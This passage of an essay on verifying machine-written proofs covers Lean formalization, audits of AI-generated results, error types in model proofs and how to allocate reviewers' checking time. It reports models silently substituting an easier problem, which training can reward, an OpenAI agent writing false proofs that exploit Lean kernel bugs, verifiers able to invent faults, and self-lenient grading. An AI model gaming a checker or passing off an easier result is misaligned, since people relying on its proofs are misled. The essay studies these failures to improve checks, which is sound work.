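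Such differences arise because an AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0, however, the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

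This does not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes result, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. The risk is that someone will use a lemma from the written paper elsewhere, assuming that Lean has checked it. Having a model translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language would not remove this risk, since someone would still have to check the translation.

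### An error report that was itself wrong

OpenAI had already published ten results in August, in a paper of nearly 250 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined the Lean files and found no placeholders for missing proofs and no added axioms. It left human readers to check whether the Lean statements match the claimed results, and warned that a mistake in a statement causes no visible failure.

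Sienicki and Sienicki audited the written proofs in 18 documents, each about one chapter. Their current record contains no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results. An early version of the audit reported one in Chapter 6, and this change is a reason to be cautious about lists of AI errors.

The chapter is about games in which cooperating players, who may share entangled quantum particles, play n rounds at once. Let D be a set of rounds, W_D the event that the players win all of them, and Wᵢ the event that they win round i. A lemma in the chapter uses the condition

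average over rounds i outside D of P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ

The early audit objected that the condition was reversed, as if it were about winning the other rounds instead of losing them. This would have been a serious mistake, because a condition about winning would not limit the players' chance of winning every round in D as the condition about losing does. If the average chance of losing is above δ, at least one round outside D has a chance of losing above δ. Adding that round to D multiplies the players' chance of winning every round in D by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, 50 such steps bring the chance below 0.6%.

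But the condition in the manuscript was correct. The manuscript uses a small bar over Wᵢ to mean "not", and the formula criticized in the audit had no bar. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. They point out that the steps between a typeset proof and a reviewer can change the mathematics. A lost bar could also make a wrong formula look right. This is a practical problem for AI checkers, which often read extracted text.

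The reviewers confirmed no errors in Chapter 8, but one of them did not consider some of its analysis fully checked. The lack of confirmed errors is therefore weaker evidence of correctness there than in the other chapters.

Ten human-written papers could plausibly pass the same test. Eleven of the 84 papers that Bergman reviewed had a wrong result. At that rate, ten papers chosen at random would have no wrong results about a quarter of the time.

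The complaint that still stands is about credit. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's announcement had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Such an announcement can be wrong about earlier work even when the theorem is correct. Missing citations also make a proof harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know where an idea came from can't compare it with the source.

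### What models got wrong in First Proof

More detailed evidence of how machine-written proofs fail comes only from older models. First Proof is a set of ten questions that came up in mathematicians' research, with answers they had not made public. The people who posed the questions also judged the models' answers. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, among the strongest models then available, got nearly all the questions wrong.

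OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an unreleased model's attempts at all ten First Proof problems. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five were probably right, but one attempt that had first looked correct turned out to be wrong. The descriptions of the wrong answers are more useful than the scores, which are out of date because OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems eight months later.

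*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures that the mathematicians reported into four types. The table's last column matches each type with the most similar kind of error in human work.

| Type of failure | Example | Nearest kind of human error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Lemmas that do not exist, attributed to real topologists | Unsupported lemma |
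| Smuggled premise | A false claim presented as a "fundamental result" | Unsupported lemma or hidden assumption |
| Silently changed problem | An easier, known family of polynomials in place of the one in the question | Proved statement that differs from the claimed one |
| Local steps that may not fit together | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no check that the changes agree where they overlap | Omitted possibility |

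The smuggled premise in the table comes from a model's answer to a question by Martin Hairer. He asked whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both give probability zero to the same events. The answer is no. The model's proof starts from the claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one, which is false in three dimensions. The later steps follow correctly from this claim to the wrong answer, so a referee could check all of them and find nothing wrong.

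The last type of error is very close to Kempe's mistake. Each local change to the surface is valid alone, as each of his colour swaps was, but the proof never shows that the changes are valid together. Mohammed Abouzaid, who posed that question, noted that such a proof looks complete.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. Each proof was wrong and had at least one smuggled premise, but the researchers confirmed no invented citations.

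The sample is small and selected. It covers three questions, chosen because earlier reports had found invented citations or smuggled premises there. The citation test was also lenient, because it accepted a reference if any author's surname matched a search result. An invented paper attributed to a real mathematician could therefore pass. One entry passed with the wrong initials for Douglas Ravenel. Six of the 22 citations remained undecided.

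To find smuggled premises, a program searched the eight proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a model judged whether each one hid an unproved claim. This method found a smuggled premise in four of the proofs. All five sentences the model confirmed were real cases, but a tool that is right only 60% of the time would also get all five right about 8% of the time.

The four proofs it missed were harder to catch because nothing in their wording indicated an error. In one, the model applied a real theorem about an integral as if an extra factor in the question made no difference, although the question was about the effect of that factor. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that stronger models make more errors like this one because they have learned more real theorems that they can misapply. They have no data on this, but if they are right, checking would become harder.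 A checker can discover with one search that a paper does not exist, but has to read a real theorem's conditions and understand the problem to find out that the theorem does not apply.

### How these errors compare with the human record

Most of these errors closely resemble ones that people make. Human authors make sign errors, omit hypotheses and apply theorems whose conditions aren't met, and OpenAI's models seem to have done at least the first two. The First Proof failures also match the list Guo and colleagues made in 2025, in which hidden assumptions were common.

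That fits the prediction that models will rely on the kinds of error reviewers already miss in human work. But the support is weak, because a model trained only to imitate human papers, and never against a verifier, would make the same kinds of error.

One of the two less familiar failures in First Proof is the invented citation, which honest authors almost never produce. It appeared in the selection argument as an example of a new kind of error. The only citation problem listed among the October revisions was an outdated reference. Invented citations may have become rare in stronger models, or readers may not have found them yet.

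The other error is silently changing the problem. Human authors sometimes prove something other than what they state, but an author whose proof falls short can usually weaken the theorem and publish that instead. A model working on a fixed question gets no credit for answering a different one. It therefore has a reason to present an answer to an easier question as if it answered the original, or at least training can reward it for doing so. The mathematicians' reports do not show whether this is why the models changed the problem.

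None of these errors is evidence of intent to deceive. Mathematicians routinely use persuasive phrases like "this is a fundamental result", usually correctly. A sign error that is found within a day is especially unlikely to be a deliberate deception.

We also can't rule out that selected errors remain in the October manuscripts. The number depends partly on what the model did with the problems it failed to solve. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 360 and wrote a convincing wrong proof for each of the other 3,640. If OpenAI's own checks missed 1% of the wrong proofs, about 36 would get through, and 9% of the accepted results would be wrong. If the model instead reported failure on 90% of the problems it could not solve, only about four wrong proofs would get through, and 1% of the accepted results would be wrong.

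OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. The results with Lean proofs largely avoid this problem, provided their formal statements are right. People and models have to check the other 58% by reading the proofs.

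## How to aim checks at the errors reviewers miss

People who check the October results by reading them have limited time, and a checker who starts at the first line will spend most of it on steps the author wrote out in full. Many of the errors that survived for years were in something the author left out or took from elsewhere, so it makes sense to look for each kind of error in turn, using the check that suits it.

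### Seven checks in order

Checks that could end the review early come first, because recalculating the constants in a proof is pointless if the theorem is false.

1. Fix what the claim means. Before reading the proof, the checker writes out the theorem with every definition in full, then compares it with the abstract and the last line of the argument. This statement check finds proofs of the wrong statement, such as the First Proof answers that replaced the question with an easier one.
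2. Test small and extreme cases. The checker tries the theorem and each lemma on 0, 1, empty sets, equal values and very large ones, where hidden assumptions tend to fail. Passing is weak evidence. The claim that 2ⁿ − 2 is a multiple of n only when n is prime holds for every n from 2 to 340, but fails at 341, which is 11 × 31.
3. Ask whether the same method would prove something false. The mathematician Terence Tao recommends this for finding what he calls global errors, which a reader can detect from the argument as a whole without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that uses only the zeta function's symmetry must be wrong, because the Davenport–Heilbronn function has the same kind of symmetry but has zeros in the wrong places. This test is best at exposing hidden assumptions. It would have been less use against Kempe. The obvious place to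 try his method is a doughnut-shaped surface, where some maps need seven colours, but his argument doesn't apply there because every vertex can have six neighbours.
4. List every cited lemma and check its conditions. The checker copies the exact statement from the source, puts it beside the version in the text, and marks where the argument establishes each condition. This finds unsupported lemmas, including Roby's missing conversion.
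5. Enumerate the cases independently, before looking at the author's list. If a proof says that two circles either cross twice or touch once, the reader's own list will also include circles that never meet and circles that coincide. When an argument does two things in succession, as Kempe's did, the checker asks whether the first changes the conditions for the second. This finds omitted possibilities.
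6. Recompute signs and constants to find slips, preferably by another route. If the checker substitutes numbers, they should not make any term vanish. The false formula (x + 1)² = x² + x + 1 is right at x = 0, but at x = 1 the two sides are 4 and 3.
7. Formalize the steps that carry the weight, meaning those that would bring down the result if they failed and that the earlier checks have not settled. The checker can state routine lemmas as explicit assumptions and have Lean check only how they fit together, which is a good way to find hidden assumptions and missing cases. In the OCB2 proof, the step to choose was the one page that joined the two halves, rather than the eight pages of harder mathematics.

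Scientific papers need two more checks: reviewing the study's design against a checklist and repeating the analysis from the data and code. It is best to ask for the data first because it may take weeks to arrive.

### How to divide three hours

How much time to spend on each check depends on who wrote the argument. Suppose a checker misses 20% of slips, 40% of omitted cases and 80% of unsupported lemmas, and each hour spent looking for one kind of error halves the miss rate for that kind. The table compares three ways to spend three hours. The last three columns show the share of errors the checker would still miss.

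| Hours on slips, cases and lemmas | Remaining miss rates | Honest author | Model trained against the old checks | Arguer who picks the weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 16% | 39% | 40% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 25% | 12% | 40% |

The honest author's errors are 60% slips, 30% omitted cases and 10% unsupported lemmas. The even split is best for this author. Multiplying each share by its miss rate gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08, so the first hour spent checking each kind removes 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04. A second hour on any kind would remove at most 0.03, which is less than the first hour removes on any of the three.

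If an arguer knows the checker's plan and uses only the kind of error most likely to pass, it doesn't matter how common each kind is in honest arguments. The checker has to lower the highest miss rate. Spending 0, 1 and 2 hours on the three kinds leaves each with a miss rate of 0.2, so the arguer gains nothing by choosing one kind over another.

The fourth column uses the mix of errors that the selection formula gave at a temperature of 0.1, in which about 93% are unsupported lemmas. If that mix stays fixed, the checker should spend all three hours on lemmas. But if developers train the model against the new checks, its errors can shift to omitted cases, which still pass 40% of the time.

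Often the checker doesn't know which kind of author wrote the argument. Suppose a share s of wrong arguments come from authors who pick the weakest point, and the rest come from honest authors. The even split then misses 0.16(1 − s) + 0.4s of the wrong arguments, while the 0, 1, 2 plan misses 0.2 of them whatever s is. The two are equal at s = 1/6, so in this example the checker should concentrate on the weakest points if more than one wrong argument in six comes from an author who picks the weakest point.

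Real checks won't all halve a miss rate in an hour, and some errors do more harm than others. The same reasoning works if the checker estimates how much harm another hour on each check would prevent, which requires knowing the miss rates at least roughly.

### What AI checkers catch

AI checkers miss errors too, at rates that can differ greatly between models. Son and colleagues tested ten models released in early 2025 on SPOT, their collection of 91 acknowledged errors. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. With four attempts per model, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images but fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Adding a second, different model can therefore help more than switching to one with a better average score.

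Only 6.1% of o3's reports matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms, saying that further real errors were highly unlikely. That seems too confident, because Bianchi and colleagues later found several mistakes in the typical published paper and confirmed 83% of those they examined. Some of o3's supposed false alarms may have been real but minor errors.

Studies of planted errors have found similar results. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert 713 errors, each invalidating a central claim, into papers accepted at a leading AI conference. The best model, GPT-5, located 19.2% of the errors with three guesses per paper and 39.1% with ten. Xi and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. Human reviewers also found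 more errors when they had a checklist.

A checker can also reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could name the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling that a solution was flawed but worse at naming the flaw.

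The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for a wrong reason, much like wrong proofs of true theorems. The best model named the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers did so in 26%. On a wider collection of arguments about programs, the figures were 77% and 60%. The human score of 26% may partly reflect disagreement about how to describe the faults. Recchia and colleagues warn that their mix of errors may differ from the mix a deceptive model would produce.

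Newer models have uneven abilities too. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), when GPT-5.5 writes proofs, it makes relatively few unjustified leaps and leaves few proofs incomplete, but it overlooks many such errors when it checks other proofs. So a developer can't assume a model will catch the kinds of mistakes it avoids.

Models can also do statement checks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gave models an ordinary problem, its Lean version and a description of one type of fault to look for. The models flagged most of the faulty statements but also many good ones. They were better at detecting explicit differences, such as mismatched definitions, than subtle changes in meaning caused by Lean's conventions. In a case described in *M2F* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro and other models missed a fault in a Lean statement. Repeated failures to prove the statement led experts to the fault.

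These results suggest giving machines the work whose output a person can confirm quickly, such as finding counterexamples, recalculating numbers and looking up citations. People can then spend their time deciding whether the statement means what it should and whether the machine's objections are right.

### A verifier trained to read proofs

Developers can also train a model to check proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with proofs that experts had scored as sound (1), sound with minor faults (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). They rewarded a verifier for giving scores close to the experts'.

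The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and added its rating to the reward. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model also measured this improvement, so some of the gain could come from fault lists that it rated too highly.

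The verifier then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. On hard problems, the final system checked each candidate proof 64 times and stopped early if a proof passed every check. If each check independently has a 90% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is only about 0.1%. But repeating the check doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier can never detect.

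Experts graded the best proofs and confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training against a verifier can therefore work well on contest problems. It's less clear how well it would work on research papers, which are longer and rely on many more cited results. In the last two rounds of training, the models also labelled new proofs without human help. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with the experts' judgments, but a proof with a flaw that both models missed would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

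### Where AI checkers are too generous

Models tend to give proofs too much credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 machine-written answers to competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. Six AI graders that saw only the problem and the proof scored them 0.9 to 2.6 points too high on average.

Many of the proofs deserved low scores, so a grader making random mistakes would also have scored too high more often than too low. But giving graders a list of what each proof had to establish reduced every grader's bias, to between 0.4 points too low and 1.0 too high. A reference solution alone helped less. This suggests that the graders had been giving credit to proofs that looked complete, and that they needed to know which steps to look for. Nobody has such a list for a new theorem, so the checker has to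 write one, which is another reason to list the cases before reading the proof.

Models are also lenient towards their own work and that of related models. *Verification Mirage* found this with medical images, and Shao and colleagues saw it in mathematics. When their proof-writing model judged its own proof in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work.

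Checking steps can't settle some arguments, such as a case for why an experiment would be informative. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

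Even that 60% is weak evidence of skill, because a model that guessed would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two scored near chance and one scored below it. Models do better on narrower questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. So an AI checker may be useful for testing a step but a poor guide to whether the whole project is worth doing.

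### Limits of formalization

Lean's checks are not affected by fatigue or by how impressive a proof looks, but they cover only the statement Lean is given. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It also distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the system. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second group, regardless of intent.

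The manual recommends a tool called comparator for such proofs. The checker writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through Lean's kernel again and confirms that it proves that statement. This prevents a submitter from changing the statement unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the checker wrote the wrong statement.

An author can also put the difficult part of a proof into the assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, but this list leaves out premises stated in the theorem itself. For example, "If P is true, then P is true" can be proved without unusual axioms, but the proof doesn't show that P is true.

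The company AIX Global Innovations released a package like this in September 2026, after announcing that it had solved all six remaining Clay problems. AIX truthfully reported that none of its results used extra axioms, but Ivezic (2026), in *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, found that four of its final results started from unproved premises containing the hard mathematics. The Navier–Stokes entry only defined what someone would have to prove. The Hodge conjecture entry was arithmetic about two short lists of numbers.

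Premises can also contradict each other, as in a theorem about every number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. Such a theorem is true because it applies to no numbers. A checker can rule out such a contradiction by finding one example that satisfies all the premises. This small extra test belongs with the statement check.

Finally, the program that checks proofs can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let specially written code make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the bug could also get past comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

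More fixes followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with reporting one bug, which he found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs that exploited it. Nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs.

These bugs required unusual, deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt an ordinary Lean proof. They matter more when developers train a model using Lean to check its proofs, because Lean will accept every invalid proof that exploits a bug, and the OpenAI examples show that models can find such bugs. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping Lean up to date and running important proofs through several independently written checkers.

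### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far measured how often people and AI checkers miss each kind of error in research proofs and then trained a model against those checkers to see which errors it made. Without such an experiment, checkers have to guess the miss rates they need to decide how to divide their time.

Experimenters could start with proofs that someone has already faithfully formalized, so they can be confident the originals are correct. They would keep each original and make five altered copies, each with a different error: an omitted possibility, an unsupported lemma, a hidden assumption, a slip, or a stated theorem that differs from the one proved. The other two kinds of error would require a separate study because they need papers with data.

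Each flawed version should have only one planted error, serious enough to invalidate the proof, because some reviewers in the medical trials may have stopped early and left other errors unlisted. Each reviewer would see only one version of a given proof. Reviews of the originals would show how often reviewers object to correct proofs.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a suitable rule for scoring checkers. A checker gets credit only for identifying the same specific defect that expert referees had established, so a rejection alone would not count as finding the error. Someone could apply this rule to a review without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

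One hundred reviews of each version would estimate each miss rate to within about ten percentage points. At three hours per review, the 600 reviews would take one person about a year of full-time work (1,800 hours). Reaching that precision would take more reviews than this, because reviews by the same person or of the same proof are not fully independent. AI checkers could review the same texts much more cheaply.

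The experimenters should also record which individual errors the human and AI checkers both miss. A person and an AI checker that each miss 40% of unsupported lemmas will both miss 16% of them if their misses are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. Having both look for unsupported lemmas is worthwhile in the first case, but in the second the time would be better spent on a different check.

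Next, the experimenters would publish their predictions and train one model against the same AI checkers and a comparison model rewarded for correctness. People could not supply the thousands of verdicts training needs, so they would review a sample of the arguments the AI checkers accepted. Including some false statements among the problems would help, because any accepted proof of one must be wrong. Experts would then sort the errors by kind without knowing which model had made them.

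The most useful comparison would be between planted and learned errors of the same kind. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of planted unsupported lemmas but 70% of those in the trained model's arguments. The classification would then have identified the right kind of error to check for, but the planted examples would have made such errors seem easier to catch than they are. The experimenters would have to use the 70% figure to divide the reviewers' time, and measure it again whenever the model or the checks changed.
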